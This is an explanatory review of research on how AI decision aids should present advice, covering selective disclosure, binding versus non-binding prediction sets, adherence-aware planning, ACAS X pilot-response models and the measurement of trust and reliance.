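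The choice of rule matters less when advice is usually good. The second test used the sixteen-label photographs from the study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, with non-binding lists as the advice. People were right about 77% of the time without a list and 85% with one. Selective disclosure did best, at about 86%, when it could show lists in up to 90% of cases, so withholding a few lists was only about one percentage point better than always showing them. The uncertainty rule matched selective disclosure only once it could show lists in up to 80% of cases, which left few to withhold.

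### Two studies of selective disclosure

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments, one with 273 people classifying photographs and one with 272 classifying emails. Each person judged 20 items. Some could ask for advice when they wanted it, up to a limit of 6 or 14 times. For the others, the system decided when to give advice, within the same limits.

| | Photographs, user asks | Photographs, system decides | Emails, user asks | Emails, system decides |
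|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| Advice followed | 93% | 91% | 96% | 85% |

On photographs, people did significantly better when the system decided (p = 0.025). On emails there was no significant difference (p = 0.762), but people were less likely to follow advice they had not asked for (p < 0.001).

To see how much this mattered, the researchers recalculated accuracy as if people had accepted every piece of advice the system volunteered. Accuracy on emails rose significantly, from 82% to 85%, but was not significantly better than the 83% achieved when people chose whether to ask for advice.

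One explanation for the lower adherence is that people value things more when they have chosen them, which Giacchetta and colleagues note is consistent with earlier psychological research. Another is that people ask for advice when they are unsure and therefore more willing to be persuaded. The comparison covered only items that the policy had selected for advice, but among users who could ask, it counted only those who did. The photograph study may have found no significant difference because complying was easier, since choosing any label on the list counted as following the advice.

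The gain on photographs is also hard to interpret. Participants who could ask for advice knew that, in a tie for a cash bonus, the person with fewer requests would win, so they had a reason to ask for less help on a task where help was usually good. The experiment had no group that received advice at random, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing the right photographs from that of showing more lists. The researchers acknowledge that they compared the two arrangements as a whole.

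The wording of the notice may have mattered too. When the system withheld advice, participants read that it had determined assistance was "not required". People could easily take this to mean that the item was simple, although the system may have withheld advice because it predicted that the advice would mislead them. A more neutral notice would avoid this false reassurance.

The policy was also much better at choosing which photographs to give advice on than which emails. The researchers counted advice on an item as useful if people in the earlier study had been more accurate with it than without it. At the higher budget, the policy gave advice on 71% of the test photographs and reached about 97% of the useful cases. On emails, it gave advice on 46% and reached about 52% of the useful cases, hardly better than choosing at random. The email classifications are noisy because the earlier study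 collected only about six judgements per email, roughly half of them with advice. This shortage of data would also make it hard for any method to learn which emails people need help with.

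## Should users be allowed to choose outside the set?

Designers have to decide whether users must choose from the set the system shows. With a binding set, the designer controls how often the right answer is missing, and users don't have to judge when to trust the system. A non-binding set lets users act on information the classifier may not have. For example, a patient may have told the doctor about a recent trip abroad, which makes a tropical disease plausible even if the set omits it.

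Letting users choose outside the list can raise accuracy, but the higher the coverage, the better users have to be at telling good lists from bad ones. At 95% coverage, 50 of every 1,000 lists omit the right answer, and users who must choose from the list get all 50 cases wrong. Suppose users who can leave the list get 20 of them right. They will also sometimes reject one of the 950 good lists when they would otherwise have picked correctly from it. If they do this more than 20 times, or for about 2% of the good lists, the freedom to leave lowers accuracy. At 80% coverage, 200 lists omit the right answer. With the same 40% success rate, users would get 80 of these cases right, so they could wrongly reject up to 10% of the 800 good lists before accuracy fell.

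### An experiment that tried both versions

The photograph study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared the two versions directly. The researchers recruited members of the public online and showed them photographs of everyday things such as chairs, boats and birds, with enough visual noise added that people sometimes misidentified them. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The researchers collected answers for every set that the system could produce for each photograph, so they could compare the two versions at every width.

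Binding sets gave higher accuracy than non-binding ones across all competitive settings. Their accuracies converge only when the permitted error rate is very high, because most sets are then empty and both versions let people choose from all sixteen labels. Accuracy then falls back towards 76.0%.

The researchers looked at the answers people gave with non-binding sets to find out why. Some participants found the right label when the set omitted it, but a consistently larger number went outside a set that contained the right label, and so got the answer wrong. This count slightly overstates the harm of letting people choose outside the set, because some of those who did so would have picked a wrong label from inside it too. The accuracy curves already account for this, and they still show higher accuracy with binding sets.

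The bandit search for the best width also worked well when users had to choose from the set. Even when the researchers scrambled the results for every photograph to break the search's main assumption, one of the algorithms found a width that gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

### Can these participants stand in for experts?

The study offers some evidence that skilled people also benefit from smaller sets. When the researchers split participants by accuracy, the better half also chose more accurately from smaller sets, except on very easy images. However, this comparison was between sets of different sizes, so it doesn't show that skilled people are better off when they have to choose from within the set.

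A more serious problem is that the participants had no information that the classifier lacked, since both saw the same noisy photograph. Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to give the best decisions when a person has no information beyond the model's, and many studies have found that statistical models beat human judgement under these conditions. But a doctor or a judge may notice things that are hard to record, such as a patient's attitude or a defendant's remorse. The main argument for letting experts choose outside the set depends on this kind of knowledge, so the photograph study could not test it.

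The study also used the same kind of photograph to calibrate and test the system. If a hospital buys a new scanner, coverage may fall without anyone noticing, and a binding set would then force more errors than the designer intended.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that one collection of images is a narrow basis for general conclusions, and they call for studies with experts such as doctors. Cost is one obstacle, since even their experiment with lay people cost £7,150. Their results make a good case for binding sets in routine labelling work, where the images stay similar and the worker has no extra information, but they are weak evidence for imposing such sets on doctors.

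### Do people notice a bad list?

Three other research groups tested only non-binding sets. Their experiments show how people use the freedom to choose outside the set, but not whether binding or non-binding sets are better.

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, ran two small experiments with photographs. In the first, 15 people saw the classifier's top answer for each of 18 images, and another 15 saw a set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, so these figures show no gain in accuracy, although the abstract says that sets improved team performance. The lack of a gain is surprising, because the researchers had included six images for which the top answer was wrong and the set contained the right one. Trust in the model did rise, from 5.9 to 8.0 on a ten-point scale. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate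 gain in accuracy.

The second experiment had 60 participants and 15 images, and for three of the images the set contained only wrong labels. People who saw these sets could give another answer, but 93% of the time they picked one of the listed labels, so they got at most 7% right. The reported averages imply that the other group, which saw no set for these images, got roughly a quarter right. Three hand-picked images are limited evidence, but in this case allowing people to answer outside the set barely helped them.

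*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named objects shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the classifier's top three labels, and one saw a conformal set, whose length varied. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what that coverage was.

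People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with three-label lists on all three tasks, and also more accurate than people without help. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and people could tell from their varying length when the classifier was unsure. In a follow-up test with the emotion task, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% when the researchers made the sets longer at the same coverage, which suggests that length matters. Sets did not consistently make people faster.

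The trial also recorded how often people chose an answer from the list:

| Task | Stated coverage | Chose from the three-label list | Chose from the conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

People given conformal sets chose an answer from the set about as often as the set contained the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the sets' varying length may help people see when to trust a set. But the totals don't establish this. If 8% of sets omit the right answer and people choose outside the set 8% of the time, they may still be rejecting sets that contain it. A researcher would need to count how often people reject sets that contain the right answer separately from how often they reject sets that omit it, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did.

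### When the classifier fails

The strongest experimental evidence for letting users choose outside the set comes from images that the classifier handles badly. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each from a list of 1,000 labels. Four images were ordinary photographs, and the researchers had distorted the other twelve with effects such as blur, snow or frost. Participants saw either no advice, the classifier's top label with its confidence score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set. Anyone who disliked the suggestions could search the full list.

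Overall accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with a conformal set. Accuracy varied widely around these averages. On easy distorted images, people did best with a single label (about 90%) and worst with a conformal set (about 80%), although every list contained the right answer. On hard ordinary photographs, people with conformal sets were right about 74% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels, but only 53% of the time when they averaged about 51 labels.

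The hard distorted images are the most informative for the dispute about binding sets. The researchers divided them into two groups according to the length of the conformal set:

| Advice | Shorter sets: list has the right label | Shorter sets: people correct | Longer sets: list has the right label | Longer sets: people correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top label | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
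| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

If people had been required to accept the top label, they could not have labelled any of the first group of images correctly, and at most 10% of the second. People who were free to search reached 17% and 41%. Being able to choose another label therefore helped a lot when the classifier failed, but it did not fully protect people, because those with no advice did better still. In the second group, the top-ten list lowered accuracy from 52% to 30%, even though people could ignore it.

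Conformal sets kept 90% coverage on these images by growing to an average of 30 labels in the first group and 91 in the second. The coverage guarantee no longer applied because the calibration images had no distortion, so a designer can't count on the same result elsewhere. People shown the sets that averaged 91 labels were only as accurate as people with no advice. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions in such cases.

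People also seem more willing to reject one label than a whole list. On the distorted images, about 3% of participants with a single suggestion accepted it every time, while 48% of those with conformal sets always chose from the set. Staying within the set is partly reasonable, because the sets included the correct label far more often than the single suggestions did. But it also means an "Other" button may have little effect if the list is long enough to contain something plausible.

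### What is known about professionals

None of these experiments tested professionals, and studies of professionals have not settled whether they should have to choose from the recommended set. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised test in which physicians saw simulated patients. Their top three diagnoses included a correct one in 65% of 120 consultations without AI and 75% of 140 consultations with it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 12 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from about 3 to 23. The result shows that diagnostic advice can help doctors, but the test did not compare advice they can reject with a list they must choose from.

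An older study, *The virtual reference radiologist*, found less benefit. Radiologists included the right diagnosis among their three diagnoses in 75.4% of cases without AI and 78.3% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did this work in May and June 2023, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

Work on conformal sets in medicine has mostly tested the sets themselves. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists a randomised trial with radiologists as future work. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the sets of labels several experts gave the same images. The conformal sets reliably contained the right class but often included unlikely ones too. A doctor who keeps seeing implausible options may stop taking the list seriously, and requiring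 the doctor to choose from it would not solve that problem.

A designer may also be unable to promise that a binding set will rarely force a disastrous mistake. In medicine, severe errors matter most, but they are rare in the data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that builds sets and chooses actions to limit severe errors, then tests whether there is enough evidence to certify the limit. It could certify an overall limit of 5% for two of three medical imaging tasks, but it could not certify 1% for any of them. With the method's full correction for making many claims at once, even a record with no errors would have contained too few severe cases for certification.

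Letting professionals choose outside the set seems sensible when the stakes are high, at least until someone has tested systems with and without this option on them. The experiments with lay people suggest that the option will cause some errors and correct fewer bad recommendations than designers might hope.

### How should someone decide from a set?

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to both versions, which is that coverage doesn't give people a rule for making decisions. If a doctor has accurate probabilities for each illness and knows how bad each mistake would be, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. Sets leave out the probabilities, so there is no equivalent rule for using them.

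Some people use sets to check a judgement they have already made. For example, a doctor might think illnesses A, B and C have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then see a set with 95% coverage that contains only B and C. The doctor might divide the 95% between B and C in the original ratio of two to one. This gives B 63%, C 32% and A the remaining 5%, so the doctor switches from A to B. The calculation is natural but unsound, because it treats the average coverage as the probability that this particular set contains the right illness.

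Others consider only the set from the start. A user who does this crudely might treat B and C as equally likely and forget about A. But nobody can examine 1,000 labels carefully, so it may be worth studying the few in the set closely and ignoring the rest. A binding set makes everyone use this strategy, including people who had good reason to think A was correct.

Among participants given conformal sets in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 39% described looking at the predictions first and judging whether they were accurate, and 23% described forming their own idea first. According to Hullman and colleagues, doctors in a 2022 interview study wanted to use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Neither use requires the doctor to choose one diagnosis from the set.

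#### Preparing for the worst case

The main reply to the objection is that sets suit people who want to avoid bad outcomes. Such a person considers the worst result each action could have if one of the listed options is true, and takes the action whose worst result is least bad. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that this rule is the best one for someone who knows only the set and its coverage, and who wants the strongest possible limit on losses in, say, 95% of cases.

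This cautious user doesn't care how bad the other 5% of cases are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that this can be dangerous. Consider a patient with a rash, where the set contains only minor conditions and the doctor has two options:

| Action | Worst loss if the illness is in the set | Worst loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a cream | 10 | 1,000 |
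| Refer to a specialist | 20 | 30 |

The worst-case rule recommends the cream, because 10 is less than 20. Wang and Dobriban instead minimise the highest expected loss that is consistent with the coverage. When the worst loss outside the set is larger than the worst loss inside it, this is

worst expected loss = worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

With 95% coverage, α is 0.05. The cream scores 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 59.5 and the referral scores 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 20.5. The referral's score is lower, so the doctor should refer the patient. The cream is the better choice only if coverage is above about 99%.

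The proof assumes that coverage is at least 95% for every kind of patient, which designers usually can't guarantee. Wang and Dobriban used average coverage in tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, and their method still made fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule.

Their result also suggests a compromise on binding sets. A system could restrict which diagnoses a doctor records as most likely but let the doctor order tests for an unlisted illness. The doctor could then guard against a dangerous omission without being sure that the set was wrong.

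### Letting the person propose the set

Noorani and colleagues designed a system to limit harm in which the person proposes a set and the AI revises it. This system is also an alternative to both versions, because the person uses their private knowledge to propose the set before the AI narrows it and doesn't have to challenge a finished list.

The designer's two limits determine the final coverage. Let ε be the highest permitted chance that the AI removes a right answer the person had listed, and δ the highest permitted chance that it fails to add one the person had missed. If the person's lists contain the right answer with probability q, then

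final coverage ≥ q × (1 − ε) + (1 − q) × (1 − δ)

Suppose a doctor's lists contain the right illness in 80 of every 100 cases. If ε is 5%, the AI may remove the right illness from at most four of those 80 lists, and if δ is 40%, it must add the right illness to at least 12 of the other 20. Final coverage is then at least 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88%.

The designer calibrates the two limits separately, using only cases that the person got wrong for the second. A more accurate person provides fewer of these cases. If an expert's lists are right 95% of the time, only about ten of 200 past cases can be used to learn what the expert tends to miss.

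Noorani and colleagues tested the method on image classification, numerical prediction and medical diagnosis from text. With suitable limits, the joint sets had higher coverage than sets from the person or the AI alone, were shorter, or both. These tests measured the quality of the sets, but someone still has to make the final choice, so the designer must still decide whether users may choose outside the set. An expert who helped build the set might object less to being restricted to it. Proposing a list also takes time, which a pilot or an emergency doctor may not have.

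### How often do people and AI together beat both?

Supporters of both versions hope for complementarity, but experiments typically fail to find it, according to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, which cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues.

The results with prediction sets are mixed. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people with conformal sets beat the classifier only on the object task, where unaided people already did better than the classifier. On the emotion task, people with sets reached 59.1%, compared with 67.2% for the classifier alone. They also fell short of the classifier's 91.1% on the name task. On the object task, sets tended to make people less accurate than they were unaided for the kinds of object that the classifier recognised badly, such as bandages and buckets. The players in the wildfire game beat the AI agent by only about 2%.

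*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* offers one explanation, which applies even to perfectly rational users. It considers a person who has to estimate a quantity and gets a second estimate from an AI of unknown accuracy. If the person knew exactly how the AI's estimates related to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, the person can be sure of benefiting only under stricter conditions. It is enough that the AI's estimates have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and that the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guaranteed benefit requires that

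covariance of the errors < minimum covariance of the AI's estimate with the truth × share of the variation in the person's estimate that is error

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. If the AI's minimum covariance with the truth is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in the person's estimates is error, the covariance of the errors has to stay below 0.2. If only 10% of the variation is error, as with a better forecaster, the limit falls to 0.05. It is therefore harder to guarantee that AI advice will help more accurate people.

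The paper found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. Asking the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Prediction sets seem to show a similar overlap. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, unaided people did worse on items for which the classifier produced longer sets.

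When users and the classifier make the same errors, complementarity is harder to reach, but there is also less reason to let users choose outside the set. If the classifier omits the right answer mostly in cases that people would have got wrong anyway, a binding set does little extra harm. An expert with information that the classifier never receives is more likely to make different errors, so letting that expert choose outside the set is more useful.

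## Planning advice for users who follow only part of it

Users who are allowed to choose outside a recommended set will sometimes do so. If the decisions are independent, the designer loses only the benefit of that one recommendation. The loss can be larger in a series of decisions, because someone who takes one recommended step and skips the next may end up worse off than if they had ignored all of the advice.

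An AI system can recommend one of two plans. Plan A is worth 100 if the user carries out both of its steps and 0 otherwise. Plan B is worth 70 regardless of what the user does after the first step. Plan A is better for a user who always finishes. But if users who have taken the first step carry out the second only 60% of the time, plan A is worth 60 on average, which is less than plan B. Plan A is the better advice only if they carry out the second step more than 70% of the time.

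How often users take the first step doesn't affect the comparison between the two plans, provided they are equally likely to take it under both. Users who reject it fall back on their usual practice and get the same result either way. But the value of their usual practice determines whether advising A is worse than giving no advice. If usual practice is worth 65, users who complete A 60% of the time would be better off without the advice.

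A binding action set could solve the problem by leaving only A's second step available to anyone who has taken the first. But a system that advises a doctor often can't block the alternatives, so it has to plan for a doctor who may stop halfway.

### Building the user's habits into the plan

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, turn this idea into a general method. They start with a Markov decision process, the kind of model behind the sepsis and wildfire systems, and describe the user with two inputs. The baseline policy is what the user habitually does in each state. The adherence level, θ, is the probability that the user follows the recommendation at a given step instead of the baseline policy. The user's behaviour is then a mixture:

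chance of an action = θ × its chance under the advice + (1 − θ) × its chance under the baseline policy

The designer uses this to set up a new decision problem, in which the choice is what to recommend:

1. For each state and each possible recommendation, add θ times the expected reward of the recommended action to 1 − θ times that of the habitual one.
2. Blend the chances of reaching each next state in the same way.
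3. Solve the resulting problem with the usual methods.

The best advice under this method can't do worse than the user's habits, because the system can always recommend the habitual action. Higher adherence also never lowers the best achievable result. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice from a system that ignores adherence does arbitrarily worse than the user's habits.

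Their example could describe a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. The doctor's habits score 0.50, and the new plan scores 0.55 if the doctor always follows it. The doctor would handle the step after the new treatment badly, but this does no harm until someone prescribes the treatment. At 50% adherence, the average score falls to about 0.28. The new plan beats the doctor's habits only above 95% adherence.

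Partial adherence can also help. If the doctor's habitual next step is unusually good instead of bad, 50% adherence scores about 0.78, better than either the habits or the plan alone. This can happen only when the plan isn't the best one.

The method was tested on two simulated problems. In one, an owner decides whether to repair an ageing machine or wait. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose, and lower doses score better as long as the patient survives. The table compares the ordinary best plan with advice that accounts for adherence:

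| Problem | User's habit | Largest loss from ignoring adherence | Adherence above which there is no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | always wait | 13.34% | 88% |
| Treatment | always low dose | 6.52% | 82% |
| Treatment | always medium dose | 0.97% | 51% |
| Treatment | always high dose | about 0% | 20% |

Users' default behavior therefore matters as much as how often they fall back on it. For a machine owner who habitually waits for a breakdown before making repairs, the largest loss was only 4.01%.

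A designer can ignore adherence when choosing what to recommend if the action in one case has no effect on the next, as with separate patients, and users are equally likely to follow any recommendation. Partial adherence then reduces the benefit of the best advice but does not change which advice is best.

A designer who knows only a range for adherence can protect against the worst case by planning for the lowest value. If users follow A's second step between 60% and 80% of the time, the cautious advice is B. Recommending B gives up 10 points if the true figure is 80%.

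### Learning how often users follow advice

In practice, the designer has to estimate adherence from what users do. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, combine this estimate with Q-learning, which updates the estimated long-run value of an action after each step. Their algorithm estimates adherence, θ, as the share of observations in which the user followed the advice. It then values the next state as θ times its value under the best recommendation plus (1 − θ) times its value under the user's habits. The designer must know those habits in advance, and the habits must specify a single action in each state.

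The adherence count is misleading when the advice matches the user's habit, because nobody can tell which of the two the user followed. Suppose the advice matches the habit in 60 of 100 cases, and the user follows the advice in 12 of the other 40. Counting every match as adherence gives a rate of 72%, which is enough to recommend plan A, but the rate is only 30% in the 40 cases where the advice and the habit differ.

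In simulations of stock ordering and machine repair, Faros and colleagues' algorithm did better than both ordinary Q-learning and the user's habits at adherence levels above 50%. Below that, it was only slightly better than the habits.

Chen and colleagues let adherence vary by state and by recommendation. One of their algorithms starts by assuming that users will follow every recommendation, then lowers its adherence estimates as it observes what they do. It always plans with the highest plausible estimates. Because higher adherence never lowers the best achievable result, this leads the algorithm to try every promising recommendation.

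Users can lose a lot during the trials. If they complete plan A 60% of the time, the system would need more than 90 observations of the second step before the top of a 95% confidence interval fell below 70%. Until then it would keep recommending A, and users who started it would lose 10 points each on average. In medicine it would be safer to begin with a low estimate of the completion rate and raise it.

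### What silence adds

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, saying nothing has the same effect as recommending the habitual action. The two differ in Chen and colleagues' model, which assumes that a user who rejects a recommendation always does something else. Suppose a doctor would choose surgery in 80% of similar cases without advice and, when advised to operate, follows the advice 70% of the time. The advice lowers the chance of surgery to 70% in Chen and colleagues' model, but raises it to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94% in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's, because there a doctor who disregards the advice may still decide to operate.

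Either could be true of real users, so a designer should compare what people do with and without the advice, as selective disclosure does.

A second algorithm from Chen and colleagues learns when to give advice without prior knowledge of the task, the user's habits or their adherence. It first explores to collect data, and can then use the same data to work out good advice for any penalty or any limit on the average number of recommendations per game. They tested it on a version of the video game Flappy Bird in which a bird collects stars and must avoid walls, using one simulated player that chased stars and another that avoided walls. With a penalty of 0.3 stars per recommendation, the algorithm mostly gave no advice to the star-chaser where there were few walls, or to the wall-avoider where there were few stars.

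Both 2023 papers tested only simulated users, who behaved exactly as the models assumed.

### Evidence from real users

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment in Alibaba's warehouses by Sun and colleagues (2022) that supports the general idea of adapting advice to its users. An algorithm recommended box sizes without considering that some items fold or compress, so workers sometimes chose smaller boxes. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendation for orders where they thought workers were more than 50% likely to overrule it. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The change applied to single orders, so the experiment did not test whether planning ahead for non-adherence works over a series of decisions.

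The workers also had a good reason to disagree, and the new advice was probably better partly because it accounted for something they knew. The adherence model treats such overrides as a fixed habit and does not use them to improve its advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite a field experiment with a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71.24% of a tool's recommendations and profitability fell by 5.77%. But their overrides increased profitability for newer products, on which the tool had little data. A designer who used a single rate for all overrides would miss this difference.

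The wildfire experiment avoided the need for an adherence model, because its action sets were binding.

### How ACAS X plans for slow pilots

TCAS relies on a large collection of hand-written rules to handle pilots who don't respond as expected. Its successor, ACAS X, instead takes its advice from a table computed in advance by solving a Markov decision process. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that this process includes uncertainty about the pilot's response.

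This approach draws on *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011), which gave the simulated pilot a 1-in-6 chance of starting to respond each second. The average delay is then five seconds, the delay TCAS is designed for, but about a third of pilots have not responded by the five-second mark. When the advisory changes, the pilot has a 1-in-4 chance each second of switching to the new one. In one version of the model, the pilot keeps following the old advisory until then. The system therefore reverses a descent in more situations, to allow for a pilot who keeps descending after the display changes to "climb".

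The system chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for a first alert and another 0.01 for a reversal, so an alert is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a near collision by more than about one percentage point. In one simulated encounter, the expected penalties were 0.044 for a descend advisory, 0.046 for no alert and 0.055 for a climb advisory, so the system issued the descend advisory. It then used the aircraft's vertical speed to update the probability that the pilot was complying, and used that probability to choose later advisories.

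Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared systems built on different assumptions over half a million simulated encounters. The table gives near collisions per 100,000 encounters:

| How simulated pilots respond | System that expects fixed delays | System that expects random delays | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delays | 5.8 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Random delays, continuing with the old advisory after a change | 9.3 | 6.5 | 20.6 |
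| Random delays, ignoring all advisories for a time after a change | 14.0 | 7.2 | 26.9 |

Planning for unreliable pilots barely reduced safety when pilots were reliable, and it roughly halved the number of near collisions in the least favourable case. It also raised the share of encounters with alerts from 11.5% to 12.9%. The simulations had no sensor errors, and the researchers chose the response probabilities themselves, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact figures.

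Holland and colleagues later reported that ACAS X left 1.48% of the near-collision risk that would exist without any system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Their comparison used a standard model of pilot response, so it gives little information about how either system performs when pilots don't respond as expected.

### How response assumptions change the estimated risk

Even a correct average response rate can give the wrong estimate of risk. In 2018, Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, used radar records to estimate how likely pilots are to respond in different situations. They then ran almost four million simulated encounters through the collision avoidance system TCAS and analysed those in which its first corrective advisory was to climb or descend. When they gave each encounter its own response rate, the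 estimated risk was higher than when they applied the average rate of 66% to every encounter, by 21% if both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% if only one did.

The difference arose because the estimated response rates tended to be lower where a response would help most. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of encounter. In the first, following the advisory cuts the chance of a near collision by 10 percentage points, and pilots respond 90% of the time. In the second, following it cuts the chance by 50 points, and pilots respond 42% of the time. Multiplying the average response rate by the average benefit of following the advisory gives a reduction of 0.66 × 30 = 19.8 points. The real average reduction is (9 + 21) / 2 = 15 points.

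The true gap may be smaller than 21%. Some of the low response rates came from recorded encounters in which pilots could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore the advisory. The simulations applied those rates to head-on encounters where a response was essential, and pilots might respond more often in such an emergency.

Response rates can also change which advisory is best. If a climb would remove 90% of the risk but pilots follow the advisory half the time, it removes 45% on average. If a descent would remove 80% and pilots follow that advisory three-quarters of the time, it removes 60%. Londner and Moss warn that a system designed around a uniform response could choose the climb.

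### When adherence varies or changes

An average can be just as misleading for individual users. Suppose 60% of people follow every recommendation and 40% follow none. Everyone who takes plan A's first step will also take the second, so A is the better advice. A model that assumes each step has a separate 60% chance of being followed would recommend B, and everyone who follows advice would lose 30 points.

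Adherence also depends on what the system recommends. Doctors may accept a small change of dose more readily than a large one. If a large change would improve the outcome by 10 points but doctors accept it 30% of the time, recommending it gains 3 points on average. Recommending a moderate change that would improve the outcome by 6 points, and that they accept 70% of the time, gains 4.2. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method can account for this, but it needs an adherence level for every combination of state and action. The sepsis model, with 750 states and 25 treatments, would need 18,750 of them, many for situations that rarely occur.

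Users also change their behaviour as they get to know a system. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest re-estimating adherence as new observations arrive. But if early users reject a cautious system's advice, the system may switch to recommending what they already do, and new observations would then not show whether they would accept anything else. Occasionally recommending a safe alternative would provide that evidence.

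More experience doesn't necessarily make users' trust match the system's accuracy either. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on decisions such as whether to order a biopsy. A doctor who decides against one doesn't find out what it would have shown, so even a perfectly rational doctor may never learn how accurate the system is and may continue to overrule it occasionally, indefinitely.

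## Measuring trust, compliance and overriding

If a doctor rejects 30% of a system's recommendations, the designer can't tell from that figure alone whether to improve the advice or encourage the doctor to follow it. Some overrides correct the system's mistakes, and others reject good advice. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know the right answer and what the user would have done without the system.

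### Trust and behaviour

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance on AI advice is behavior. A nurse may distrust a dosing program but follow it because the hospital requires it. A doctor who trusts the program may still override it after reading the patient's notes.

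Questionnaire scores predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. They accounted for only 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations.

People's reports of how advice affected them have a similar weakness. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants advice from one, three or five AI advisers on three prediction tasks. Participants' ratings of pressure from the AI correlated significantly with switching to its answer in only one of the nine groups. Each group had about 30 people, so the study could have missed weaker correlations.

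*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends studying compliance and reliance as observable behaviour, without assuming what attitude lies behind them. A questionnaire can still help explain why people override a system. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measured trust separately from behaviour by asking participants to rate their trust on a five-point scale and calculating compliance and reliance from their decisions.

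### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two kinds of behaviour that an alarm system requires of its users: compliance with an alarm and reliance on its silence. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested that these might be separate dimensions of trust.

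In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make alarms less believable, while misses should reduce reliance because they make the absence of an alarm less reassuring.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that made different kinds of error:

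| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Time to respond to a true alarm | Agreement with correct silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds | 82% |

Misses affected only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it as fast as those with the perfect one, but they kept checking the gauge, so they followed the target less accurately. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance. Students responded four times slower to true alarms, and their joystick performance was worse even before any alarm had sounded, although the alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure and they had no need to check the gauge when it was silent.

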